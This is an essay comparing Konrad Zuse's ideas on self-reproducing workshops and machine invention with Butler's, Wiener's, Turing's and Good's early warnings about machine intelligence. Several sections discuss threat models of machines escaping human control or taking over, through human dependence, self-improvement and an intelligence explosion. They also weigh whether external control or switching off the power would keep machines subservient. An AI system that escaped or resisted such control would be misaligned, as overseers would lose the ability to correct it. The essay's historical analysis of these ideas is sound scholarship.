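# Konrad Zuse and early warnings about machine intelligence: Butler, Wiener, Turing and Good

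## Who the five were, what they wrote and what they knew of one another

Konrad Zuse (1910–1995) was a German engineer who built the first working program-controlled computer, the Z3, in Berlin in 1941. From the early 1940s he made notes on workshops that could build copies of themselves, and in 1957 he told an audience in Berlin that such workshops might lead to machines better than people at invention and mathematics.

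Four English-speaking writers are better known for such ideas. Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English novelist, suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving and might come to rule people. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Alan Turing (1912–1954), a British mathematician, worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer and in 1951 gave two talks on whether machines could think. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician, argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far surpassing any person in every intellectual activity, would design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion".

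Butler, Wiener, Turing and Good are all known for warning early about machine intelligence. Zuse mostly is not, and whether he should be depends partly on what counts as a warning. Here, a warning is a statement that machines may cause harm or escape control, with some reason why, so a forecast of powerful machines is not enough by itself.

### Zuse and his machines

Zuse studied civil engineering in Berlin. In a 1987 talk at Lund in Sweden, *Computer Design – Past, Present, Future*, he recalled that he began work in 1934 because he wanted bigger calculating machines for engineers. He said he had not then heard even of Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of the first general-purpose calculating engine. He took a job at the Henschel aircraft company in 1935, but soon left and set up a workshop in his parents' apartment.

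Zuse built four machines over the next ten years, which Rojas (2023) describes in *Konrad Zuse's Early Computers*. The Z1, built between 1936 and 1938, was entirely mechanical and never ran reliably. The Z2 was a small trial of electromagnetic relays, the switches then used in telephone exchanges. The Z3 used relays throughout, about 2,400 of them by Zuse's count, and bombing later destroyed it. The Z4 was nearly finished when the war ended. Zuse got it out of Berlin and hid it in an Alpine village. The ETH, the technical university in Zurich, rented it for five years from 1950. All four calculated in binary and took their instructions from holes punched in film.

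Zuse's early computers lacked the conditional branch, an instruction that selects the machine's next instruction according to a result it has already computed. Rojas regards this as their main weakness. Without it a machine could only work straight through a list of steps, or repeat a single loop if somebody joined the ends of the tape. Zuse said later that he had understood the need, but that branching was of little use unless the program was stored in memory, and his machines had too little memory for that. In the Lund talk he listed it among the features he had planned for the Z4 around 1942. The Z4 got it only because the ETH would not take the machine otherwise. So Zuse was not extrapolating from anything his own computers could do when he imagined machines that invent.

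Zuse came closer to the subject of machine intelligence in his written work. In 1945, stuck in the Alps with no means of building hardware, he wrote up the Plankalkül ("plan calculus"), a programming language meant for logical problems as well as arithmetic. A programmer could use its notation to state a logical condition and the steps for computing it. Zuse had learned chess so that he could test such a language on it, since the game combines many kinds of data in a small space. Rojas calls the Plankalkül the first high-level programming language proposed. It had little effect at the time. Zuse was busy with his business in the early 1950s, when other people began designing languages, and the full text did not appear until 1972.

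Zuse re-established his business, Zuse KG, in 1949, and it delivered 251 computers in twenty years. It ran short of capital and lost its independence in 1964. Siemens later took it over, and Zuse was free to go back to research. His main technical paper on self-reproducing machines, which can build working copies of themselves from materials they are given, dates from 1967.

Accounts of Zuse's wartime work differ. Goldstrasz and Pantle, in *Computers During World War Two*, portray him as a civilian inventor who scavenged parts from waste boxes and made one compromise, a special calculator that Henschel used to correct the wings of flying bombs. They write that he never received a contract or order. Rojas's account is safer to rely on, since he wrote much later and after decades of work on the machines. He reports that a successful demonstration of the Z3 brought Zuse's firm a loan and then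 a military contract for the Z4.

Zuse's isolation is less open to dispute. Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing, spoke at the Hamburg ceremony in October 1979 where Zuse received an honorary doctorate, and the university printed the day's speeches as Ceruzzi, Jessen and colleagues (1979), *Dokumentation der Kolloquiums zu Ehren von Prof. Dr. e.h. Konrad Zuse*. Ceruzzi explained that wartime secrecy kept news of the machines inside Germany until after 1945, and that the Allied investigators who then found Zuse in the mountains seem not to have understood what they were looking at. Zuse also said that his group had had no connection with the work in America and England.

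### The texts

Butler wrote his first piece on machines while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand. According to Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin* (2020), he sailed there straight from Cambridge in 1859 and got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he landed. He published the piece as a letter in the Christchurch newspaper in 1863 and went home the next year. Two more pieces on machines followed in 1865, and he then developed the idea into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon*. Wiener, Turing and Good wrote after the first electronic computers existed, or while engineers were building them. The table lists their texts and Zuse's by date.

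| Date | Author | Text | Form and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 1863 | Butler | "Darwin among the Machines" | Letter to *The Press*, Christchurch, under the name "Cellarius" |
| 29 July 1865 | Butler | "Lucubratio Ebria" | Letter to the same newspaper |
| 1865 | Butler | "The Mechanical Creation" | Essay in a London journal, *The Reasoner* |
| 1872 | Butler | *Erewhon*, chapters 23–25 | Satirical novel for general readers |
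| 1941 | Zuse | Notebooks | Private handwritten notes |
| 1948 | Wiener | *Cybernetics* (enlarged 1961) | Scientific book, partly mathematical |
| 1950 | Wiener | *The Human Use of Human Beings* | Popular book |
| 1951 | Turing | "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" | Talk for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme in Manchester |
| 15 May 1951 | Turing | "Can Digital Computers Think?" | BBC radio talk for the general public |
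| 28 May 1957 | Zuse | Lecture at the Technical University of Berlin | Ceremonial speech, printed as an extract |
| 1959 | Good | "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" | IBM research report of a lecture, for specialists |
| 1960 | Wiener | "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" | Article in the journal *Science* |
| 1964 | Wiener | *God & Golem, Inc.* | Short book for general readers, drawn from lectures |
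| 1965 | Good | "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Long paper in a computing annual |
| 1967 | Zuse | Paper on self-reproducing systems | Article in a German computing journal |
| 1970 | Zuse | *Der Computer – Mein Lebenswerk* | Autobiography |
| 10 October 1979 | Zuse | "Die Emanzipation der Datenverarbeitung" | Ceremonial speech to computer scientists in Hamburg |

The form matters most with Butler, who was writing satire under a false name. Taylor and Dorin note that commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or attack it. In 1863 he treated machines as a rival species, but his 1865 letter took nearly the opposite position and treated them as extra limbs of the human body, so no single piece can be taken as his settled opinion. Good, and Wiener in 1960, wrote for fellow scientists under their own names, and what they wrote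 can be taken as their own views. Turing's talks fall in between, because he meant them seriously but was speaking to lay listeners and had no room for technical argument.

Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality* (2020), a companion chapter, that Zuse's 1957 lecture was a short speech on receiving an honorary degree, and that he ended by asking his listeners to forgive him for letting his imagination range further than was usual at scientific meetings. (One list of his honours dates the degree to 1956, but the university's archivists confirmed that the speech was in 1957.) His ideas seem to have been more than a fancy for the occasion, because he had written down similar thoughts in his private notebooks in 1941 and he started building hardware in the 1960s.

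Zuse's autobiography was published in Munich in 1970, followed by a second edition from Springer (1986) and an English translation, *The Computer* (1993). A remark in the translation may therefore date from well after 1970, and should be treated as a 1970 opinion only if it also appears in the first edition. The translation's appendix includes an extract from the 1957 lecture, which is easier to find than the original printing.

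### Who had read or met whom

Turing knew Butler's work. He listed the machine chapters of *Erewhon* among the references to his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", though with the wrong year, and he named the book again in the "Heretical Theory" talk when he spoke of machines taking control. Good knew Turing well from Bletchley Park, where he joined the codebreakers in 1941, worked under Turing as a statistician, and talked with him about chess and thinking machines. Wiener wrote in the introduction to *Cybernetics* that he had discussed the fundamental ideas of the subject with Turing in England in the spring of 1947.

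It is less certain that Wiener took anything from Butler, since sharing Butler's worry does not show that Wiener had read him. Taylor and Dorin discuss Wiener's 1961 chapter on self-reproducing machines without tracing it to Butler, and Wiener liked to use other stories as warnings, such as Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw".

Zuse was outside this circle. He named neither Butler nor Good in his 1979 Hamburg speech, where he discussed the people who had mattered to computing, nor in his 1987 Lund talk, where he again described his idea of a self-reproducing factory. Two short talks cannot prove that he had never read *Erewhon*, but no evidence connects him to it. Taylor and Dorin hear "echoes" of Butler in Zuse's 1957 lecture because Butler and Zuse both imagined a group of different machines reproducing together, but they do not claim that Zuse borrowed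 the idea.

Of the other four, Turing is the one Zuse may have met. Heinz Billing, who built early computers in Göttingen, wrote in his memoirs that a group of British specialists from the National Physical Laboratory, including Turing, came to the town in 1947 to question German researchers, and that Zuse gave a talk about his relay machines. Bruderer (2013), in *Did Alan Turing interrogate Konrad Zuse in Göttingen in 1947?*, looked for supporting evidence and found almost none. Zuse did not mention such a meeting in his memoirs. Neither his son Horst nor Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges knew of it, and the laboratory's papers in the national computing archive contain no trace of it. Billing had also told the story in print in 1982, but that account is not independent evidence, and by 2012, when he was in his late nineties, he no longer remembered the details.

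Billing's list of those present is also doubtful. He put Arthur Porter in the party from the laboratory, but Porter had left the laboratory for a professorship by October 1946. The visit to Göttingen that Porter described in his memoirs was in March 1946 and had another purpose. The historian Hartmut Petzold thinks Turing's name may be an error. Bruderer concludes that Billing's report does not prove the meeting took place, which seems right. It is plausible that Zuse was questioned in Göttingen, because Billing says separately that this was how he got to know Zuse, but the only evidence for Turing's presence is Billing's memory.

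The evidence is better for the following year. Letters in the Deutsches Museum in Munich show that Zuse and his friend Helmut Schreyer were at the National Physical Laboratory from 15 February to 4 March 1948. Turing was then on leave in Cambridge, and nobody knows whether he and Zuse met. Brian Carpenter reports that Zuse told him, over lunch at the physics laboratory CERN on 17 June 1992, that he had known nothing of "On Computable Numbers", Turing's 1936 paper on the universal machine, before 1948. The date fits the London visit, when Turing's colleagues questioned Zuse and could easily have mentioned the paper. If Zuse remembered correctly after more than forty years, the notebooks of 1941 and the Plankalkül owe nothing to Turing.

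Zuse gave his eventual view of Turing and Wiener in the Hamburg speech. He said that Turing's ideas had become famous and that "Turing computability" was now a fixed term among theorists, but that the work was very abstract, had little to do with practice, and so had hardly influenced the development of computers. He repeated the point in milder words at Lund eight years later. He said that Wiener's ideas had caused a considerable stir in their day, but that Wiener too had hardly influenced computer development directly. Some people had tried for a time to make computer science a branch of cybernetics, he said, but had failed. The English version in the same volume loses his point about Wiener's influence because it mistranslates *kaum* ("hardly") as "merely".

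Zuse's verdict on Turing is too harsh. In the same speech he credited John von Neumann with a strong influence on computer design, and von Neumann had read "On Computable Numbers" before the war and gave it to his engineers at Princeton to study. Turing had also designed a computer himself, in 1945. Zuse was judging Turing and Wiener as an engineer, by what they had contributed to building computers, and he did not discuss what either had said about machines outthinking people or escaping their control. He may have had little chance to know what Turing had said, since neither of the 1951 talks was published in Turing's lifetime. But Wiener's books were widely read, and Zuse knew at least of the stir they had made.

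## Machines that reproduce themselves: Butler, Zuse and Wiener

### Butler's argument

Butler first made his argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to *The Press*, and developed it most fully in *Erewhon*. He presents the novel's chapters on machines as extracts from a treatise by an unnamed Erewhonian, whose countrymen destroyed their machines after reading it.

The argument starts from how quickly machines had developed. They had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while plants and animals had changed very slowly. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of the three chapters, the treatise writer supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and points to how far machines have come in the last thousand. He does not fear any existing machine, but he fears how fast machines are becoming something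 different.

Butler's next premise, which he stated in 1863, is that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. People keep the machines that serve them well, scrap the others, and build the next ones with improvements. The middle chapter, *The Machines*, explains why people cannot simply stop improving them. Machines cannot struggle against one another, so people do it for them. Anyone who uses inferior machines, or makes too little effort to invent new ones, falls behind competitors who try harder. Each person therefore has a reason to improve machines, even if everyone would dislike the result. This is the best part of the argument because it does not assume that machines have wishes or plans.

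In 1863 Butler described humans and machines as dependent on each other. He wrote that losing every other animal in Britain, and all foreign trade, would cost a fearful number of human lives, and that machines would be as badly off or worse if humanity died out. By 1872, in *Erewhon*, he put more emphasis on human dependence. People who lost every tool, and all knowledge of how to make more, would be extinct in six weeks apart from a few stragglers. He added that nobody could undo the change by giving up steam. The population had grown because of it, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of mouths without adding any food.

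Butler concluded from these premises that machines would become the dominant kind, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need human servants. He did not expect a revolt, because he thought the change would be too gradual for any generation to feel a shock.

Butler's argument is weak where it moves from dependence to dominance. People depend on wheat at least as much as on steam and have bred it for thousands of years, yet nobody thinks wheat dominates them. The treatise writer answers this kind of objection by saying that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", which restates the conclusion. Butler also thought people were giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which wheat lacks and which would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity.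 The conclusion then depends on how far self-regulation will go, and in 1863 there was little evidence for that.

Butler did not endorse the argument, so it is a mistake to quote it as his considered belief. In his preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, dated June 1872, he denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he declined to name. The reasoning may still be better than he allowed.

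### Bees, clover and extra limbs

Butler's 1863 answers to the obvious objection that machines do not breed are hard to reconcile. He wrote that helping machines to give birth would "remain always in our hands", but a few lines later that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs because people would want them to. He also noted that machinery was already making machinery.

In *Erewhon* Butler changed the definition. The treatise writer argues that a reproductive system is any system for reproduction, so a machine that systematically produces another machine has one, even if people do part of the work. Red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee (the bumblebee), but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way.

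The treatise writer argues that a few classes of machine may do the breeding for the rest. A critic could object that machines do not produce their own kind, since thimbles come from a machine and not from other thimbles. The writer answers that a butterfly lays eggs rather than butterflies, and that most ants and bees never breed at all. He adds that it is misleading to think of a steam engine as a single creature. It is "a city or society", in which every part has its own special breeders and other machinery puts the parts together.

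By this definition, the machines of 1872 were already reproducing, with the factories and their workers as the reproductive system. But the definition is very broad. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued in 1962 that reproduction always depends on both the thing copied and its surroundings. One of his examples, which Taylor and Dorin retell in *From Idea to Reality*, was a yawn, which reproduces itself very well in a room full of people. If yawns qualify, saying that machines reproduce means little unless we also say how much their surroundings contribute.

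Butler also published a rival view, *Lucubratio Ebria*, in *The Press* in July 1865, four weeks after "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the first argument. He called it a mistake "to consider the machines as identities, to animalise them", and blamed "a previous correspondent", meaning himself. He now described machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. In his account, an early ape picked up a stick, and its descendants became "machinate" mammals. A spade lengthens the arm, a pocket-book holds the memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. A rich man has more limbs than a poor one and is in that sense a more highly organised animal.

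If machines are limbs, they are not a rival species to fear, because limbs do not compete with their owner. In *Erewhon* Butler gave this view to a second writer, the only one who seriously tries to answer the first writer's treatise. The second writer worries instead that machines will make life so easy that weak bodies survive and the human body wastes away. The Erewhonians decide that the first writer has the better case, but Butler may have leaned the other way. In his 1901 preface he recalled that the limb view had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he still thought sound. He made no such claim for the first writer's view.

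### Zuse's technical germ cell

Butler saw machine reproduction as spread over the whole of industry, while Zuse wanted to put it in one workshop. In his 1957 lecture, Zuse wanted to extend automation, then used mainly for mass production, to products made singly or to order. Zuse Institute Berlin's *Assembly Line Self-Replicating Systems*, a page from the archive of his papers, describes the idea as a universal factory that turns raw materials and energy into many kinds of product.

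If those products include every machine in the factory, the factory can build a second one. This is difficult because each machine may need others to make its parts. A lathe can shape the spindle of another lathe but cannot cast its iron bed, so the workshop also needs a foundry, and it must be able to make the foundry's equipment too. Engineers say that a workshop able to make all its own equipment has closure, and Zuse hoped to achieve this by combining enough different machines.

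Zuse then asked how small the starting set of machines could be. A simple workshop could build the machines it lacked, then use those to build others, until it became a complete plant, so the plant would not need to copy itself whole. He called the simplest workshop that could do this the technical germ cell.

Zuse then imagined shrinking the germ cell by having it build a slightly smaller copy of itself. That copy would build a smaller one, and so on down to a microscopic workshop, which he called the "real germ cell". The process would then run in reverse, with each workshop building a larger one until it produced a factory of ordinary size. Future engineers would plant factories this way and supply them with materials and energy.

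If a workshop is 10 metres long and each copy is half the length of its parent (illustrative figures, not Zuse's), the length after *n* generations is 10/2ⁿ metres. Since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million, after only twenty generations the workshop is about 10 micrometres long, roughly the size of an animal cell. Twenty doublings would return it to 10 metres.

The same arithmetic shows why this is difficult. Each halving divides surface area by four and weight by eight, so after twenty generations, surface effects such as sticking and friction from films of moisture are about a million times more important relative to weight than they were at the start. Precision is an even bigger problem. If the original workshop makes its parts accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, an exact scale copy would need an accuracy finer than the width of an iron atom by the sixteenth generation. The design would have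 to change repeatedly as the workshops shrank, and each workshop would have to be able to build the next design. Zuse knew that different physical principles and manufacturing methods apply at different sizes. He named this as a significant problem for later research but went no further.

In the lecture, he also left out the information that would control all this building, as Taylor and Dorin observe. A biological germ cell carries its instructions in its DNA, but Zuse's 1957 version had no equivalent.

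John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, had worked out that missing part by 1948. His design has a unit that builds whatever machine a coded tape describes, a unit that copies tapes, and a unit that controls both. Given a tape describing itself, the machine builds a second machine and supplies it with a copy of the tape. Because the machine uses the tape once as instructions and once as something to copy, the description never has to contain a description of itself. Changes to the tape pass to the offspring, so such machines could evolve and become more complex. But unlike Zuse, who had started with the engineering, von Neumann set aside fuel, energy and repair, and assumed a supply of ready-made elementary parts.

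### How much help from outside

Wiener approached self-reproducing machines through learning, in a chapter on both subjects added to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. The chapter compares what an individual learns in its lifetime with what a species acquires through evolution, and only its last few pages deal with reproduction. Wiener's example was an electronic circuit that automatically comes to imitate another. Both circuits receive the same random electrical noise, and additional apparatus uses their outputs to adjust the imitator until it responds as the original does.

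Three years later, in *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained why he counted this as reproduction. He distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does what the original does. In his sense, a machine reproduces itself when it causes another machine, not yet committed to any task, to work the way it does. He also concluded that a copy that differed slightly from its original could serve as the pattern for further copies that kept the differences, as evolution requires.

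Taylor and Dorin object that the circuit being imitated takes no active part in its own reproduction, since the extra circuitry does all the work. They are right, and in Butler's terms the circuit is like clover that depends on the bee for nearly everything. Wiener's machines also build nothing. They need a finished machine to adjust, so his account leaves out the problem of materials and parts that occupied Zuse. The account also has little to do with Wiener's fears, which were about machines that learn.

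By 1967 Zuse had a name for outside help of this kind. In a paper that year, which Taylor and Dorin summarise in another chapter of their history, *More Recent Developments*, he called it the *Rahmen*, or frame. The frame is the environment in which a self-reproducing system can function, including whatever takes in its products. It may supply raw materials, energy, information, tools or finished parts. The more elaborate the frame a system needs, the less autonomous it is, so autonomy is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Wiener's circuit needs a far larger frame for what it does than a bacterium in a pond does.

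Zuse could also use the frame to plan his work, starting with a system that needed a great deal of help and then reducing that help. His main suggestion was to standardise parts radically, so that the frame had fewer kinds to supply. He also proposed to leave information and control outside the system altogether, so what had been a gap in 1957 was a deliberate choice ten years later. He admitted that this made it unclear how far the system could still be called self-replicating, but he suspected that it would be the most useful design in practice.

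Zuse then tried to build the SRS 72, an automatic assembly machine made from standardised modules and meant as the starting point for a self-reproducing system. He seems never to have got it working, and he abandoned it in 1974. Nobody has established why. The project is little evidence of whether a self-reproducing system would work, since assembling prepared parts is only the last stage of making a machine.

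In the 1979 Hamburg speech, which Ceruzzi and colleagues printed, Zuse called a workshop that could copy its own machine tools a distant goal. (The English version omits "distant".) For the near term he proposed *eigenbezogene*, or self-related, systems, which would not reproduce completely. Their machine tools would consist as far as possible of the kinds of parts they produced, as in a self-sufficient economy, and people could belong to the system. He considered von Neumann the leading figure in the theory and thought miniaturisation might one day make it practical. He said that computers were already calculating the patterns for making miniature circuits and automatic plotters were drawing them, so computers were to some extent already replicating computers.

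That last remark is close to Butler's view, whether or not Zuse had read him. Drawing a circuit pattern is one step among many, and people and other machinery did the rest. By von Neumann's standard, this was not self-reproduction. It counts as self-reproduction only if a reproductive system may include outside helpers, as the Erewhonian accepts.

The speech also contains a more ambitious idea, which Zuse had already raised in 1957. He contrasted a germ cell, which develops by itself because it contains the laws of its own development, with a system of axioms, from which a mathematician has to derive the theorems. This is hard to reconcile with the 1967 paper, in which the instructions come from outside. Zuse evidently still wanted a cell with its own program, and had put it off because a machine without one would be easier to build.

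### Whether outside control answers Butler

Butler and Zuse both had the idea of different kinds of machines reproducing as a group, and both expected machines to shrink. Butler thought the largest machines of his day would probably get smaller, just as the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century had led to the watch, while Zuse saw shrinking as a manufacturing method.

Butler and Zuse differed over the place of people. Butler counted people as part of the reproducing system, so in his account it already existed. Zuse wanted a new tool for production that would do without human work as far as possible, and he assigned any remaining outside help to the frame. He did not discuss competition forcing owners to keep improving their workshops, or a population that cannot live without those workshops, which are the two things that make Butler's story alarming.

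At least one of Zuse's contemporaries saw a danger in the technology itself. In 1956 Edward F. Moore, an American mathematician, proposed that engineers build "artificial living plants", machines that would copy themselves from air, water and soil and could be harvested for useful materials. He advised against letting such a machine evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". Taylor and Dorin mention no such precaution in Zuse's lecture the following year. Zuse looked forward to plants of growing complexity, and closed by suggesting that the germ cell might lead to machines more inventive than people.

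In 1967 Zuse proposed keeping control outside the system. This would prevent a workshop from multiplying on its own, because it would stop when the outside instructions stopped. The arrangement is a safeguard, though Zuse seems to have chosen it for convenience.

Zuse's frame does not rebut Butler's argument, which does not require machines to be independent of people. The frame measures how much help a machine needs, not how much power it has over its helpers. In the 1863 letter, people still help the machines reproduce but end up as their domestic animals. Butler's machines have almost no autonomy by Zuse's measure, since they need miners, stokers and engineers to keep them going, yet they still become dominant.

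The Erewhonian treatise describes an engine driver who can stop his train whenever he pleases, but chooses to stop only where other people have told him to or when something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they provide him with food and warmth, which the engine also needs, and hardly any driver has ever stopped his engine on a whim. The operators of a Zuse workshop would be in much the same position. They could withhold the program, but they would be working for an owner with competitors and supplying customers who relied on the goods.

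The treatise writer goes too far when he claims that no human action is free. If that were so, people would have had no more control before the machines than after them, and so would have none to lose. The economic point does not depend on this claim. Outside control helps against Butler's danger only while the people who hold it can bear the economic loss of using it.

"Lucubratio Ebria" treats machines as extra human limbs. On that view, a workshop that takes its instructions from people is another limb, and the warning in Butler's 1863 letter needs no answer. Zuse's writing about his machines is much closer to this view than to the letter. But a limb needs an owner who can decide not to move it, and Butler used the example of the engine driver to explain why he doubted that machines would have such an owner.

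## Machines that think better than their makers: Zuse, Turing and Good

### Zuse's mechanical brain

Zuse wrote about machine thought before he had a machine that could add reliably. In a diary entry of June 1937, which he later printed in his autobiography, he noted that he had been thinking about a "mechanical brain" for about a year. He had realised that calculation and thinking could both be broken down into elementary operations. A primitive brain, he thought, would need a memory, a selector to find things in it, and a simple device to handle chains of two or three conditions. Given unlimited time, it should be able to solve any problem of thought that a mechanism can solve, and more complicated brains would only be faster.

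This is close to what Turing had proved the year before, that one simple machine can do the work of every other computing machine. Zuse had no proof, and he left open how much of human thinking a mechanism can do, which is the point people dispute.

His definition of computing was just as broad. In a paper he wrote in 1948, quoted in *The "Plankalkül" of Konrad Zuse* (Bauer and Wössner, 1972), he defined computing as forming new *Angaben* from given ones according to a rule. Ceruzzi translates *Angaben* as "statements", which makes computing sound like logical deduction. Bauer and Wössner prefer "data", which also covers numbers, chess positions and engineering drawings. By this definition, a machine that follows a rule for finding proofs is computing just as much as one that multiplies, but somebody has to supply the rule, and an inventor usually has none to follow.

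Zuse thought that machines could take over some design work. In the Lund talk he explained that he could describe the steel frame of a building as a list of pairs, each recording that a bar joined two points. A machine could then work on the frame's design as well as its stresses. Until then, only the human mind had been capable of design. Towards the end of the war, the German air ministry commissioned him to develop a machine that would handle such lists and assemble long programs from shorter ones. The project proved too broad and never got past the design stage.

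### Chess, and a forecast that is hard to date

Chess was Zuse's test case for this kind of computing. The Chessprogramming Wiki's page *Konrad Zuse* lists two chess manuscripts from 1941 and another from 1942. In the memorial lecture *Die Ungnade der frühen Geburt*, Giloi (1997), a computer scientist who had known Zuse, counts 44 pages on chess in the Plankalkül text.

Bauer and Wössner reprint some of this work. Zuse described each square with six binary digits, three for the file and three for the rank. With files and ranks numbered from zero, e is file 4 and the second rank is 1, so the square e2 is 100 and 001. Four more digits give the piece on the square. A complete position also records whose turn it is, who may still castle and where a pawn can capture *en passant*.

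One of the routines works out whether White's king can move without stepping into check. It finds the king, looks for a neighbouring square that is empty or holds a black piece, and then confirms that no black piece could move there. Zuse had no computer that could run the routine, and it has a bug. It tests Black's moves on the board as it stood before the king moved. If the king backs away from a rook in a straight line, the routine wrongly treats the move as safe, because the king's old position still blocks the rook's path. Bauer and Wössner found mistakes in another of his programs, which checks whether a string of logical symbols is a well-formed expression.

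Giloi credits Zuse with inventing the concept of artificial intelligence, based on his chess work. That is generous, since the king routine only separates legal moves from illegal ones, which is much easier than choosing good ones. Zuse had at least thought about that next step. He included a list of how many pieces of each kind were left on the board and noted that it would be important for evaluating positions.

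He is also said to have predicted when a computer would beat the world chess champion. The evidence is a remark in the Lund talk of October 1987, where he remembered telling friends in 1938 that it would happen in 50 years. Nobody has produced a 1938 text recording the forecast. By 1987 chess computers were strong, and Zuse observed that they were not far from the goal, so he may have remembered the figure as neater than it was. Giloi writes that Zuse had expected such a victory from the beginning, but cites no dated text.

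Zuse nearly left a better record of his forecast. According to ChessBase's *From the Z1 to the Singularity* (2010), the chess journalist Frederic Friedel asked him for a predicted date in the early 1990s, and Zuse promised to give one when they met. Friedel caught flu and cancelled the visit, and they never met. In 1991 Friedel had already collected twenty forecasts, including his own, ranging from 1992 to 2040. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, in a shorter match than Friedel had asked about. If Zuse really said "50 years" in 1938, his forecast was nine years too early. Twelve of the twenty forecasts were closer, but they were made six years before the match rather than fifty-nine.

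Chess has fixed rules, however, and a machine can beat every human player without inventing anything. Zuse made a more important prediction at the end of his 1957 lecture. Taylor and Dorin report in *From Idea to Reality* that he proposed using the technical germ cell, his minimal self-reproducing workshop, to make computing devices as well. He suggested that artificial intelligence might evolve this way and might eventually carry out "inventions and mathematical developments" better than people. He gave no date and did not explain how a device that started out less capable than its makers would surpass them.

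### Turing's two talks

Turing's explanation was that the machine would learn. He had set out much of this idea in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory's director, a grandson of Charles Darwin, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay". In 1951 Turing presented his argument to general audiences.

In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing began with an objection from mathematics: Gödel's theorem and similar results show that any machine built never to make mistakes will face questions that it cannot answer but a mathematician can. He replied that mathematicians do make mistakes, and that these come with sometimes finding an entirely new method. A machine that was allowed to be wrong could do the same. This directly answers anyone who doubts that a rule-following device could make the "mathematical developments" Zuse had in mind. Taylor and Dorin's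 account of Zuse's lecture contains no equivalent argument.

Turing then described how such a machine might be educated. It would start out fairly simple and keep indexed records of its experience, which it would consult when choosing what to do. A schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. A mechanic could repair the machine or return it to an earlier state, but could not teach it. Turing wanted the two jobs kept apart because it would be easy to cheat by choosing lessons that simply built a finished design into the machine.

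Turing thought that once machines could think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

The part about conversation matters most here, because machines that learn from each other avoid any limit set by what a schoolmaster can teach. Turing's last step, from machines being cleverer than people to machines being in charge, is much weaker, because cleverer people are often not in charge of anything. He pointed to Butler's novel for the missing argument, but Butler's machines gain power because people depend on them, whether or not the machines are clever.

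The radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", was more careful. Turing argued that a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour can be calculated. If the brain is such a machine, a computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program could imitate it. He admitted that the brain might not be such a machine, since physics might make its behaviour unpredictable even in theory. He also discussed a remark by Ada Lovelace, Babbage's collaborator, that a computing engine can only do what we know how to order it to do. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would say that the machine had originated it.

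Near the end he asked where we would be if machines thought more intelligently than we did. Even if we could keep them subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

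In the first talk, Turing said that we should have to expect machines to take control. He was more cautious on the radio, where he said only "if it comes at all" and mentioned a way people might stay in charge. The radio talk is the safer guide to what he would defend, since the first was a deliberately provocative paper for a discussion group. But in both talks he treated machines that outthink people as a problem for people.

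### Good's explosion

Turing expected machines to improve through experience, while Good expected them to design better successors. Good mentioned an "explosion" of this kind in his 1959 lecture and gave the standard version of the idea in 1965, in a few sentences near the start of a long paper.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

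Good's conclusion depends heavily on his definition. If a machine is better than everyone at every intellectual activity, it is also better at designing machines. But Good compared the machine with any single person, and it takes thousands of engineers and a great deal of equipment to design computers. A machine could be better than the best of those engineers without being better than all of them together. I. J. Good might have replied that this would only cause a delay, because whoever has one such machine can presumably make a thousand copies.

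A more serious difficulty is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 1 unit of ability, and each later one adds *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds the total gain is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹. The table gives some results.

| *r* | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 50 rounds | If the rounds never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
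| 0.5 | 1.998 | just under 2 | never more than 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | about 16 | about 1,164 | grows ever faster |

In all three cases the machines always design better machines, as Good said they would. But there is anything like an explosion only when *r* is above 1, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. *r* also need not stay the same. If it is 1.1 for the first ten rounds and then drops to 0.9, the total never gets beyond about 37. That might still be enough to leave people far behind, depending on how much one unit is worth.

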